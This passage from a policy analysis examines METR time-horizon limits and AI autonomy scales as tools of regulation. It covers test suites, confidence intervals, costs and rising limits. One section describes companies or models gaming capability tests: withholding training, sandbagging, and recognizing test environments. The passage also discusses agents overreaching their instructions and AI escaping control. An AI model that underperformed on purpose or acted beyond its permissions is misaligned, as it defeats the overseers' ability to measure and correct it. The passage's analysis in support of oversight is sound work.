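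Naam is right that an hour on METR's scale isn't equivalent to an hour of an employee's work, but his evidence doesn't establish that progress is slow, because he disputes growth in the time horizon at 80% success, where the companies' data are weakest. People who want to automate research also don't need agents that work alone. By October, OpenAI's agents were running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI, although running time doesn't measure how useful the agents were.

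### Tasks that no person has finished

Understanding AI reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in November 2026 with the company's AI model, Claude. Nobody had proved it before, so there were no successful attempts from which to calculate a human time. Dividing by the human success rate, as METR did in its cross-domain study, doesn't work either, because that rate is zero.

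None of the obvious substitutes works well. The 167 years between the conjecture and the proof are calendar time, during which many people worked on the problem only occasionally. An expert could have estimated the remaining work, but would have had no similar finished task as a guide. Timing someone who reconstructs the proof now would measure how long it takes to understand a known argument rather than to find it.

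A single success doesn't establish a success rate, and companies seldom publish a full list of the open problems their models failed to solve. Successes can also be hard to count. OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results on October 6, then the next day withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and its consequences, and revised 14 others. Formal proofs that a computer can check reduce this problem, but most research outside mathematics has no equivalent.

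Alpöge also guided the work until near the end, when, by his own account, Claude far outpaced him. METR's horizon measures what a system does alone, so a joint result would not count in full even if the time a human needs for the task were known.

*The "Length" of "Horizons"* argues more generally that tasks can be hard in ways that have no common unit. Factoring the first trillion digits of π is computationally difficult, while persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine is difficult because of the person involved. The paper gives this as a reason to doubt that hours can be used to compare AI performance across many domains. METR's data partly support that doubt, since video length and freelance prices predicted difficulty poorly. The data also show that human time works well for software, so the objection is stronger against comparisons between domains than against a trend within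 one.

A ceiling can work without an exact human time for every task. If experts have spent 10,000 hours on a problem without solving it, the task takes more than 10,000 hours, and a system that solves it alone has completed a task far above a 100-hour limit. Regulators could record a minimum length for such tasks. But a narrow program that solved one old problem by searching billions of cases would also pass the minimum, so regulators would need evidence from many different problems before treating a system as dangerous.

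### Which work a ceiling should cover

The strictest rule would limit a system's longest horizon in any domain. It is simple, and a company couldn't hide a dangerous skill behind weaknesses in other domains. But it would also ban harmless specialized systems such as chess engines, which have beaten the best human players since 1997. Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher quoted in METR's cross-domain study, observed that chess engines plausibly have horizons of years.

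Measurement error also biases the maximum upward. Suppose a system has the same true horizon in nine domains, and each measurement is typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The highest of the nine measurements would be about 2.8 times the true horizon. Testing more domains would raise the maximum further, so a system could exceed the limit because regulators had tested it in more of them.

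An average would reduce this error but could conceal the danger. A system with horizons of 40 hours in software and 17 minutes in desktop tasks has an ordinary average of about 20 hours, almost all of it from the software result. Its geometric average is a little over three hours, which would fall under an eight-hour limit. Adding another domain with a 17-minute horizon would lower the geometric average to about an hour and a half, though the system would be just as capable at software. Companies would have a reason to leave some harmless skill undeveloped to keep the average down, and regulators would have to defend the weight they gave to each kind of work.

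A better rule would cover only work that could lead to a catastrophe, such as AI research, attacks on computer networks and the design of biological weapons. It would not restrict chess engines, but it would restrict a system skilled at breaking into power stations, even if that system were bad at booking travel. This rule would be hard to apply because each domain needs its own long, varied and properly timed task suite. METR's main suite includes machine learning and cybersecurity, but in 2025 METR still listed benchmarks for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and biology as possible future experiments.

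AI research requires a mixture of skills, so the rule would also have to specify which of them count. METR points out that the date of full automation depends on the last skills AI acquires, and on current evidence these may include choosing research questions. If the ceiling applied only once AI matched people at this, AI systems could first take over nearly all the programming and experiments, with a few people supplying the judgement. That could already speed up AI development a great deal. If legislators want to prevent this, the limit should apply to the checkable part of AI research, where horizons are longest and testers can measure them best. Human panels could test judgement separately, to warn if the remaining need for people was disappearing.

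It would be hard to limit a model's time horizon in AI research without also limiting it in ordinary software work. Both consist largely of writing, running and repairing code, and a general model with a 40-hour horizon in one is unlikely to have an 8-hour horizon in the other. A ceiling on AI research, the dangerous domain, would therefore also restrict many of the programming tools that companies sell.

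## Writing a limit in hours of human work

Anthropic used hours of human work in its safety rules before METR published its first time horizons. In October 2024 the company revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. The revision added a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it more thoroughly and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but would not have to stop development.

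By METR's estimates, Anthropic's models passed through that range within months. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours in February 2026. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), by a METR researcher, Anthropic had used scores on other tests to show that earlier models were below the threshold for ASL-4, its next level of safeguards. But Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests. Anthropic then asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote colleague. They said no, and the company relied on their answer.

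Since July 2026, Anthropic's policy has used the speed of progress instead. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met when progress reaches twice the fastest pace Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much to its research, and AI is the plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

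A doubling in the pace of AI progress is a more direct measure of the danger than a number of hours, but a limit set there would take effect only after AI had made researchers several times more productive. Progress also depends on computing power, so Cotra calculates that AI would have to make researchers' labour four to nine times more productive to double the overall pace, and perhaps ten times to sustain it.

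METR used horizons as a warning sign when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. It judged that GPT-5's horizon of a little over two hours was far too short for disasters such as AI taking over AI research or escaping human control. This argument would fail if GPT-5 had hidden its ability, and METR's *June-August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes two checks for that. An AI review of the model's reasoning found deliberate underperformance unlikely, and OpenAI answered a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. The leading systems of November 2026 have horizons more than ten times as long as GPT-5's, so METR can no longer offer the same reassurance about them.

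Anthropic's checkpoint and METR's comparison led to further checks, but neither set a ceiling on capability. A ceiling could stop a company from selling its best product, so the wording would have to withstand lawyers and engineers looking for loopholes.

### A sample rule

Suppose a legislature decides that no company may use or release an AI system with a 50% time horizon above 40 hours. That sentence leaves most of the rule unwritten. A fuller version might make these choices:

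| Term | Sample choice |
|---|---|
| Task suite | A named version of a software and AI research suite, with private tasks |
| Success rate | 50% |
| Scaffold | The best result from several, including the developer's own |
| Computing budget | For each attempt, the amount a person would earn for the task |
| Confidence interval | The upper end must be below 40 hours |
| Tester | An outside body with the access of an employee |
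| Timing | After training and before any use in the company's research, then again after major changes |

Whether a system is legal can depend on which version of the task suite is used to test it. A three-hour limit would have allowed GPT-5 under METR's original suite, which put its horizon at 138 minutes, and banned it under the next version, which put it at 214 minutes. Retesting old systems on each new suite would keep the comparison fair, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) covers only 14 of the 33 models that had earlier estimates. Some of the others were no longer publicly available. A law could require companies to keep old systems available to testers.

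Scaffolds may matter less than critics expected. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* originally criticized METR for not testing Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, but the post now includes a correction that METR had tried both and found no difference. Still, some models did better in METR's old software than in its new software, so it is safer to use the best of several results. A better scaffold or a bigger computing budget can also lengthen the horizon of a system that has already passed, which is why the sample rule requires retesting.

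The limit's effect depends even more on which part of the confidence interval it applies to. METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A 40-hour limit would have allowed that model if applied to the central estimate and banned it if applied to the upper end. If other intervals have the same proportions, a 40-hour limit on the upper end bans systems with central estimates above about seven hours, while the same limit on the lower end allows estimates up to about 90 hours. At the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, going from seven hours to 90 takes 13 months.

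The upper end of the estimated range is the better number to compare with a ceiling because it gives companies a reason to pay for more precise tests. If the lower end counted, companies would benefit from small test suites and noisy results.

Timing and access to information would cause practical disputes. METR's evaluations take longer than the pause of some days that Kaplan supports before a company uses a new model in its research. In its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR let the company redact any non-public information but kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. That arrangement may be enough for a voluntary review, but a regulator that banned a system would need to show its evidence to a court, even if the public never saw it.

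### What the limit is worth in time

A country that adopted the rule when its best system had a ten-hour horizon would have two doublings, or about seven months at the latest rate, before the 40-hour limit began to bind. If adopted now, the limit would bind immediately, since the leading systems already have horizons of about a working week.

If the human times are wrong by a factor of 2.3, a system measured at 40 hours has a true horizon of either 17 or 92 hours. A factor of 2.3 equals about four months of progress. METR estimated in 2025 that even a tenfold error would change arrival dates by only about two years. With today's shorter doubling time, a tenfold error would change them by one year.

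### The cost of timing people

Testers need tasks near the limit and enough people attempting them to measure how long they take. If four people each attempt 30 tasks that take 40 hours each, they work 4,800 hours in total, nearly twice the human time spent on METR's original suite. The same number of attempts at month-long tasks, each taking four 40-hour weeks, would take 19,200 hours.

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars, which implies at least $300 an hour. At that rate, the 40-hour tasks would cost about $1.5 million and the month-long ones about $6 million. Only about half the attempts at METR's longer original tasks succeeded, so timing four successful attempts at each task could double these costs.

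Thirty tasks also give only a rough estimate. Repeated runs on the same task usually give the same result, so a system's score on 30 tasks is roughly a sample of 30 successes and failures. A system with a true success rate of 50% could easily score from 32% to 68%. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.8, that range puts the horizon between 16 and 102 hours. With 120 tasks, the range narrows to between 25 and 63 hours, but timing people on them would take 19,200 hours. A suite also needs some tasks well above 40 hours so that testers can see where the success rate drops.

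A government could afford all this, but calendar time is the harder constraint. Timing people on a month-long task takes at least a month, and the testers must first write the task, fix its faults and recruit the people. If the whole process takes seven months, horizons will have quadrupled by then.

### Inferring human time from AI results

A cheaper method would estimate human time without employing people. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, start from which AI systems solve which tasks. They use item response theory to give each system an ability A and each task a difficulty Q, so that the chance of success is

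p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(A − Q)))

where g is how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. They then use the 170 tasks in METR's original suite to convert difficulty into time:

log(human time) = m × Q + n

The program fits m and n to METR's recorded times. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time, and difficulty accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of the times. A system has a 50% chance of completing a task when its ability A equals the task's difficulty Q, so its 50% horizon is the human time for a task of that difficulty. Liu and colleagues applied the conversion to tests of software repair, machine learning, office work and cybersecurity, and estimated that horizons double about every six months.

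This support for METR's trend is only partly independent, though they describe it as independent. The conversion comes from METR's human times, so any error that affects all of those times carries over. Their reason for expecting a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of time also depends on horizons growing exponentially, which is METR's finding. The good fit to recorded times is evidence for the line, though Nguyen and Fithian found that a curve fits better.

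A more serious problem for a ceiling is that BRIDGE infers human difficulty from AI difficulty. If a kind of task took people 40 hours but AI systems solved it as easily as METR's two-hour tasks, BRIDGE would estimate its human time at two hours. The estimate would hide the systems' large advantage over people, which is the kind of advantage regulators want to find.

The method also needs tasks that some AI system can already do. Liu and colleagues left out the cybersecurity tasks that no model had solved, because difficulty estimates for those tasks would have been unreliable. But a limit set above present ability depends on such unsolved tasks.

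Testers could still save money by using BRIDGE's estimates as a first guess. They could sort candidate tasks by estimated length and then time people on a third of them. For 30 tasks of 40 hours with four people each, this would take 1,600 hours of work instead of 4,800. If the estimates were wrong by a similar factor on all the timed tasks, the testers could correct the remaining estimates by that factor.

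### Gaming the test

*How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, warned that a company could raise its model's measured horizon by training on the topics METR's tasks cover. In 2025 the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, and METR's suite had only 14 tasks in that range. The descriptions of those tasks were public, and most concerned cybersecurity or machine learning. A company could buy or generate similar exercises, and a model that solved one or two more of the 14 would have a noticeably longer horizon. The post doesn't claim that any company did this on purpose, since companies have other reasons to train on such work.

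Under a ceiling, most companies would want a lower horizon, and they could exploit the same weakness to get one. In a possible example from the post, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long but none of the six between two and four hours, and its horizon came out at 59 minutes. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic may have held back training in a dangerous subject. Whether or not that happened, a company could deliberately hold back training to lower its horizon.

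Some arithmetic suggests that a developer could get a system under the 40-hour limit by neglecting a few topics. A system that solves 18 of 30 tasks at that length has a horizon of about 66 hours on METR's curve. If its developer neglects the topics of six of the solved tasks, the system solves 12 and its horizon falls to 24 hours, so it would pass the test while being just as capable at everything else.

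The usual solution is to keep the tasks private. The AI Futures Project recommends including private benchmarks for this reason, and METR already forbids outside companies that run open models on its private tasks from keeping the data. But when testers examine a company's unreleased model, the tasks usually pass through that company's computers, where they could leak. Replacing a leaked task would be expensive, since timing four people on a 40-hour task costs about $50,000. Testers could instead run the model on their own secure machines, if the company agreed or the law required it. A wide mix of topics would also help, because a company could not neglect them all without weakening its product.

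A developer could train a model to do badly whenever it recognizes a test, even without knowing the tasks in advance, or a model might deliberately underperform without the developer intending it. In November 2026 work published in METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor used AI agents to explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. This doesn't show that any model held back, but recognizing a capability test is one of the abilities a model would need to do so.

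Extra training can expose hidden ability, as the AI Futures Project proposes, but there are few long tasks to train on, and each attempt is slow. Testers would also need practice tasks separate from those in the test. If the system has been released, they could compare its test results with its work for customers. A product that regularly finishes week-long jobs for customers but fails such jobs in the test would show that its developer was hiding its ability. For an unreleased system, testers would have to examine how the company itself uses it.

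### A jump past the limit

A company could obey the rule in good faith and still train a system far above the limit. METR's time horizon estimate rose by a factor of 2.25 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A similar jump from 25 hours would produce a system at 56 hours. The intervals around these estimates are wide, so some of the measured jump may be noise, but a regulator couldn't assume that.

By then the system exists, and forbidding its use doesn't remove the risk that someone steals it or that the company uses it secretly. The AI Futures Project wants companies to have plans ready in case a training run produces a model "more capable than expected". Such a plan could name who must secure the model against theft and use, and who checks that they did. Regulators could also require tests partway through training, though a model may gain a lot of ability in the final stages.

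A safety margin would help too. A company would need permission to train a stronger system once its best one measured about eight hours, which allows for a 2.25-fold jump and a 2.3-fold error. At the current doubling time, this margin brings the restriction forward by eight or nine months. Opus 4.6 had already passed eight hours in February 2026, so with the full margin every leading company would need permission now. Legislators who found that too strict would have to choose which of the two risks to accept.

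### When the suite runs out

Once a system solves the hardest tasks in a suite, testers can tell that its horizon is long but not that it is below any particular limit. METR's suite was already short of hard tasks when *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. The METR researcher who described Anthropic's staff survey expects that if progress continues at the current rate, by mid-2027 no test from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous abilities.

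Testers run out of hard tasks because AI systems keep improving. A fixed 40-hour limit would ease this problem if it worked, because testers would never need tasks much longer than a few hundred hours. They could build the suite once and then maintain it by replacing tasks that leaked. Until that suite exists, a rule based on the upper end of the interval treats an unmeasurable system as over the limit. Companies would object, with some justification, that the regulator's slow work was holding them back, but the alternative is to allow every system that is too capable for the test.

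### Fixed and rising limits

One form of rising limit is the AI Futures Project's rule that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Horizons double two and a half times in nine months, so a company whose newest system had a 40-hour horizon would have to use one with a horizon of about seven hours for its research. The limit would rise as fast as the newest systems improved, and the rule itself would slow that improvement.

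A legislature could instead set a schedule in hours. If the limit began at 40 hours and doubled every year, it would reach 160 hours after two years. Without a limit, a horizon that began at 40 hours and doubled every 3.6 months would reach about 4,000 hours in the same period, or two working years. Companies could plan around such a schedule, but the limit would rise even if safety research had failed. Raising the limit only when companies show adequate safeguards would avoid that, but it would put constant pressure on whoever judges the evidence.

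Multiplying the hours by the same factor may also permit very unequal gains in ability, as Nguyen and Fithian found for shorter tasks. Raising the limit from 40 to 160 hours would allow only slightly more capable systems if difficulty hardly rises across that range, but much more capable ones if it rises steeply. Testers should therefore have longer tasks ready in advance, so that they can measure the new range before each increase.

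The AI Futures Project argues that extra time is worth most at high levels of ability, when the risks are greater and AI systems can do more of the safety research. This favours raising the limit quickly at first and holding it for longer later. But the group says that spending more time at lower levels may be better if rivals can easily steal or copy a company's models.

### How many hours is human level?

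By the definition used for AI, METR's human baseliners had a 50% time horizon of about 90 minutes, meaning they succeeded on about half of the tasks of that length. AI systems passed that horizon in 2025. A 40-hour limit is therefore far above the baseliners' horizon, though it seems well below human level because people complete projects that take years.

Neither figure is a good measure of what people can do. METR has played down its human success rates because the people it hired had little incentive to finish long tasks, according to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*. Someone who gives up on a difficult test after a few hours might work for months on their own project. Long projects also involve colleagues, feedback from a manager and chances to change the goal, none of which a self-contained test provides.

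The same post argues for comparing AI with these people despite the imperfect data. It suggests that AI will become as reliable as the baseliners in roughly 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty, rather than estimating when AI will reach 50% at a given task length. On this approach, human level is a success rate that falls as tasks get longer. In METR's original data, the baseliners succeeded on somewhat more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of success at that length, so it may already have surpassed them.

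A legislature that wanted a single number could choose a familiar unit of work. The table gives the time it would take to reach each one from a 40-hour horizon, if growth continued at the latest rate or at the slower rate of 2019 to 2025:

| Unit of work | Hours | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | 160 | 7 months | 14 months |
| Working year | 2,000 | 20 months | 40 months |
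| 40-year career | 80,000 | 39 months | 77 months |

The phrase "human level" could therefore mean a limit that binds today or one that binds more than three years from now, even at the faster rate. Nobody can test the longer units, and a career is mostly a series of separate tasks. A working week is easier to defend, since testers can measure it and many managers review work about once a week. The argument for it would depend on how much unsupervised work people are willing to risk, and wouldn't require proof that 40 hours is the human limit.

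A limit in hours applies to each task separately. If Cotra is right that long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, a thousand copies of a system with a 40-hour time horizon could complete years of human work without exceeding the limit.

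## Scales of autonomy

A limit in hours restricts how difficult a task an AI system can do, but it doesn't require anyone to be in charge while the system works. One engineer could run a dozen agents, each below a 40-hour limit, on a project they hardly look at. Autonomy levels address this gap by grading a system's independence.

### Three meanings of autonomy

A coding agent might work alone for six hours but ask before it publishes anything. Its granted autonomy is the set of decisions its operators let it make, which here includes most decisions but not whether to publish. Its autonomous capability is its ability to work for six hours without losing track of the task. Publishing without asking would be a sign of overreach, the tendency to act beyond its instructions. An agent can overreach regardless of how skilled it is or how strict its instructions are.

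Published definitions of autonomy differ. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as how far developers have designed an agent to work without its user's involvement, which is granted autonomy. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines it as the capacity to act without outside direction or control, which is closer to autonomous capability.

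The oil company ExxonMobil grades an AI system's permission and capability separately. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes five levels of permission based on how closely a person is involved, from "hands on" (A1) through "instructions on", "eyes on" and "mind on" to "mind off" (A5). The five levels of capability run from a model that recognizes patterns (C1) to a system that could run a whole operation (C5). A system's capability sets the highest level of permission it could use, and a risk review then determines how much it gets.

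One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out the whole job, which puts it at C4. It runs at A3, with a person approving the important steps, because a bad repair can corrupt other data. The company could run it at A2, where it would only recommend repairs, without changing its capability grade. Another system answers engineers' questions about oil wells. It could run at A3 but stays at A2, partly because a mistake is hard to undo once the wrong equipment is down a well.

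These cases show that a company can deliberately limit a system to less than it is able to do. Zheng and colleagues have not yet studied how much reviewers' grades vary, and neither of their scales covers overreach.

### Grading by the user's role

Autonomy scales began with machines that people steer. Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work in 1978, and the levels of driving automation later became a basis for regulation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts a company's AI agents by risk, traces this history and adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy.

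Feng and colleagues define each level by the role left to the user. Their example uses the same model, tools and request at every level. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarizes pages on request. |
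| L2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. They divide the work, and the user can take over any part. |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent does the work but asks the user which literature to explore. The user can request changes but may be unable to take over. |
| L4 | Approver | The agent comes back only for a password, a problem it can't solve or permission for an important step. |
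| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its log or shut it off, and nothing else. |

They also propose autonomy certificates. An outside body, such as a government institute or METR, would certify the highest level at which an agent may run, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at that level and no higher, and the outside body would check this with private tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate if a new tool or environment invalidated it.

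To find an agent's level, testers would first run it on a set of tasks without help. If its success rate reached a chosen threshold, the agent would be L5. If it fell short, they would offer approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it passed. The least help it needed would determine its level.

This test fits poorly with a scale meant to separate design from ability. An agent might fail the unassisted round because its developer made it wait for approval, or because it wasn't good enough to finish. Either way, it would be L4 if approvals and simple help got it through the next round. The level also depends on the threshold. An agent that completes 60% of the tasks alone and 90% with approvals is L5 at a threshold of 50% and L4 at 80%.

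### Grading by the system's role

An older scale from Google DeepMind describes the AI's role instead. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out six levels of autonomy, separate from its levels of performance, which run from "emerging" to "superhuman". According to the paper, greater ability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but people still choose which level to use. For example, a learner might take driving lessons in an ordinary car even if fully self-driving cars were everywhere. In 2023, the paper listed the top level of autonomy as not yet unlocked.

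Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as one of four dimensions of an agent. The others are efficacy (how much the agent can change its surroundings), the complexity of its goals, and generality (the range of its work). Efficacy depends on the surroundings as well as the agent, so on their scale an agent with limited powers over physical objects ranks the same as one with greater powers that can act only through people.

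Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, citing METR's work, suggest estimating goal complexity by the time humans need for the tasks an agent can do. In their framework, the time horizon and the autonomy level therefore measure different dimensions, and a regulator could need both.

The levels look similar side by side:

| Level | User's role, in Feng and colleagues | AI's role, in Morris and colleagues | What the system does, in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
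|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | No AI | Acts only as a person dictates |
| 1 | Operator | Tool for small chores | Does one kind of task alone |
| 2 | Collaborator | Consultant, used on request | Does several kinds, with a person ready to take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Collaborator on equal terms | Does most tasks, with a person's input on critical decisions |
| 4 | Approver | Expert that leads the work | Does everything alone in certain circumstances |
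| 5 | Observer | Fully autonomous agent | Does everything without oversight |

The scales use some of the same words to mean different things. "Consultant" means an AI that waits for a request in one scale and a person whom the AI consults in another. At the top level, Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous agent still consults people when appropriate, while an L5 agent in Feng and colleagues' scale gives people no way to contribute.

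*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) uses a different scale, whose levels rise as the user supplies less input and the developer writes less of the code that controls the agent. Mitchell and colleagues argue that each step gives up more human control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also consider full autonomy undesirable, except for systems that are contained, robustly aligned and of very limited ability.

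### One agent, several grades

Applying these scales to a coding agent that works for six hours is a fair test of whether they agree. Suppose an engineer gives the agent a goal. The agent plans the work, makes reversible edits to a copy of the code, and asks permission only before publishing.

Two further scales suit this example. *Soei* (2026) proposes a way to keep evidence of what coding agents do. Its scale has five levels, from suggesting code (L0) to merging and deploying it unattended (L4). An agent would earn each level with evidence and lose it automatically if its results worsened, for instance after a model upgrade. Mirsky's scale, which appears in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), has six levels. An agent reaches L3 on this scale only if it can recognize when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person.

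| Scale | Likely grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | L4 | The user only approves an important step |
| Morris and colleagues | 4, or arguably 2 | The AI leads the work, but only when someone invokes it |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.3 or A.4 | It depends whether publishing is a critical decision or a rare exception |
| Zheng and colleagues (permission) | A3 | The edits are reversible, and a person approves the step that isn't |
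| *Soei* | L2 | It edits without step-by-step approval but can't deploy |
| Mirsky | L2 | It asks because of a rule, without judging its own limits |

A law that banned agents "above level 3" would therefore ban this agent under Feng and colleagues' scale but allow it under three of the others. The grades differ because the scales emphasize different facts, such as whether a mistake is reversible or whether the agent can deploy its own work.

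Mirsky's scale would work badly as a ceiling, because an agent can move up a level by getting better at recognising when it needs help. The agents studied in *Agents of Chaos* sent email, ran commands and managed files by themselves, yet they appeared to be only L2, because they couldn't reliably tell when to defer to their owner. A ceiling at L2 would allow these agents but ban one that knew its limits well enough to stop for help, since that agent would be L3.

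The agent would keep the same six grades if it worked under the same rules for six minutes or six weeks instead of six hours.

Changing the agent's rules would change its grades. If it no longer had to ask before publishing, it would rise to L4 in *Soei* and A4 on ExxonMobil's scale. If the engineer could still interrupt it, it would fit no level on Feng and colleagues' scale, because the engineer would no longer approve anything but would have more control than an L5 observer. The same model would drop to L1 if the developer put it into a text editor where it only suggested the next line of code.

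An autonomy level therefore describes a deployment, meaning a model with particular tools, permissions and users. Autonomous capability depends mostly on the model and its scaffold, which is why METR can test it before release. Training, instructions and surroundings all affect overreach. To determine a system's level, a regulator would have to find out who was running it and how, and check again whenever the operator changed the settings.

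### Reading autonomy from the code

Some of those settings are visible in an agent's code, so an inspector can grade them without running the agent. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, a free software framework for AI agents. Three researchers graded each application on five attributes and then settled on a joint result:

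| Attribute | Lowest grade | Middle grade | Highest grade | Applications at each grade | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | A fixed set of tools | Any code | 0, 2, 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing | A sealed container | The internet and the host computer | 1, 2, 7 | 0.60 |
| Order of work | Fixed in advance | Flexible but finite | Unlimited | 2, 5, 3 | 0.67 |
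| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Consults about when to stop | Never consults | 2, 1, 7 | 0.65 |
| Visibility | Dashboards or explanations | Logs | No logs | 5, 5, 0 | 0.47 |

The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between raters:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is how often two raters agreed and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The overall figure was 0.64, which is respectable, but the figure for actions was 0.30. That looks alarming because what an agent can do is an important attribute.

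That figure probably exaggerates the problem. Eight of the ten applications got the top grade for actions, so raters who used the grades in those proportions would agree 68% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.30 then means the raters agreed about 78% of the time. The same calculation for human involvement gives about 84%, so agreement on the two attributes differs less than their kappas suggest. Ten applications are also too few to measure agreement precisely.

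A harder problem is that the code doesn't show everything that affects autonomy. A setting that makes an agent consult its user doesn't show whether it will ask after every mouse click or only after a long series of searches. Teams of agents are also hard to grade. Dream Team, one of the seven applications in the "never consults" group, includes a sub-agent that does involve a person. Cihon and colleagues add that users' competence matters, and that inspecting code can't assess it.

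*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but seven of these ten applications had the highest grade for working without human input in early 2025. Both statements can be true, because "fully autonomous" can mean either that an agent never consults anyone or that it can do every task without oversight.

### Autonomy in use

An agent's code shows what it may do, but users decide how much of that freedom to give it. The largest study of their choices is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions, many of them with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The researchers timed each turn from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted.

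Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lengthened from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then shortened somewhat. They lengthened smoothly across model releases, although a jump in ability should have produced a jump in running time. Anthropic infers that users' trust, harder assignments and product improvements all contributed.

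Anthropic also concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It contrasts METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with the longest turns, which lasted about 42 minutes, but warns that the figures are not directly comparable. The contrast is weak evidence because METR's estimate measures how long tasks take people. An agent seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so the longest turns may already have been close to the model's limit.

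The data on supervision are more useful. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They had largely stopped approving actions in advance and instead watched for trouble. Their agents therefore became more autonomous on a scale based on approvals but less autonomous on one based on interventions.

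Claude Code also stopped itself to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it did so more often than people interrupted it. This is mildly reassuring about overreach but, as Anthropic concedes, doesn't show that the agent asked at the right moments. Anthropic also concedes that Claude itself made many of the study's classifications.

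*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent record of real sessions, provides a partial check. Open-source developers interrupted their coding agents in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. But they also sent a correction after about 46% of prompts. Counting only interruptions would miss most of this supervision, because the corrections come after the agent has stopped.

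Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tries to measure who makes the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each one to the user or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to build it. Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, about five for novices and 12 for experts. The share of decisions made by people is the closest so far to a direct measure of autonomy, though a model determines what counts as a decision.

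*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's data to measure how much people use agents. On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee had the company's coding agent, Codex, running for 2.5 hours. The most intensive 1% of employees recently averaged about 71 hours or more a day. Daily totals can exceed 24 hours because they add up the time of agents running in parallel. Nearly 29% of users at OpenAI ran five or more agents at once at some point in the week, while about two thirds of users outside the company never ran more than one at a time.

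Someone who supervises 71 hours of agent work in an eight-hour day has less than seven minutes for each hour of that work. They might formally be an approver (L4), the same level as someone who watches a single agent all day.

People are also giving agents longer tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May, 25.6% of a sample of individual users had asked Codex to do at least one task that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. The figure counts requests, whether or not Codex completed them.

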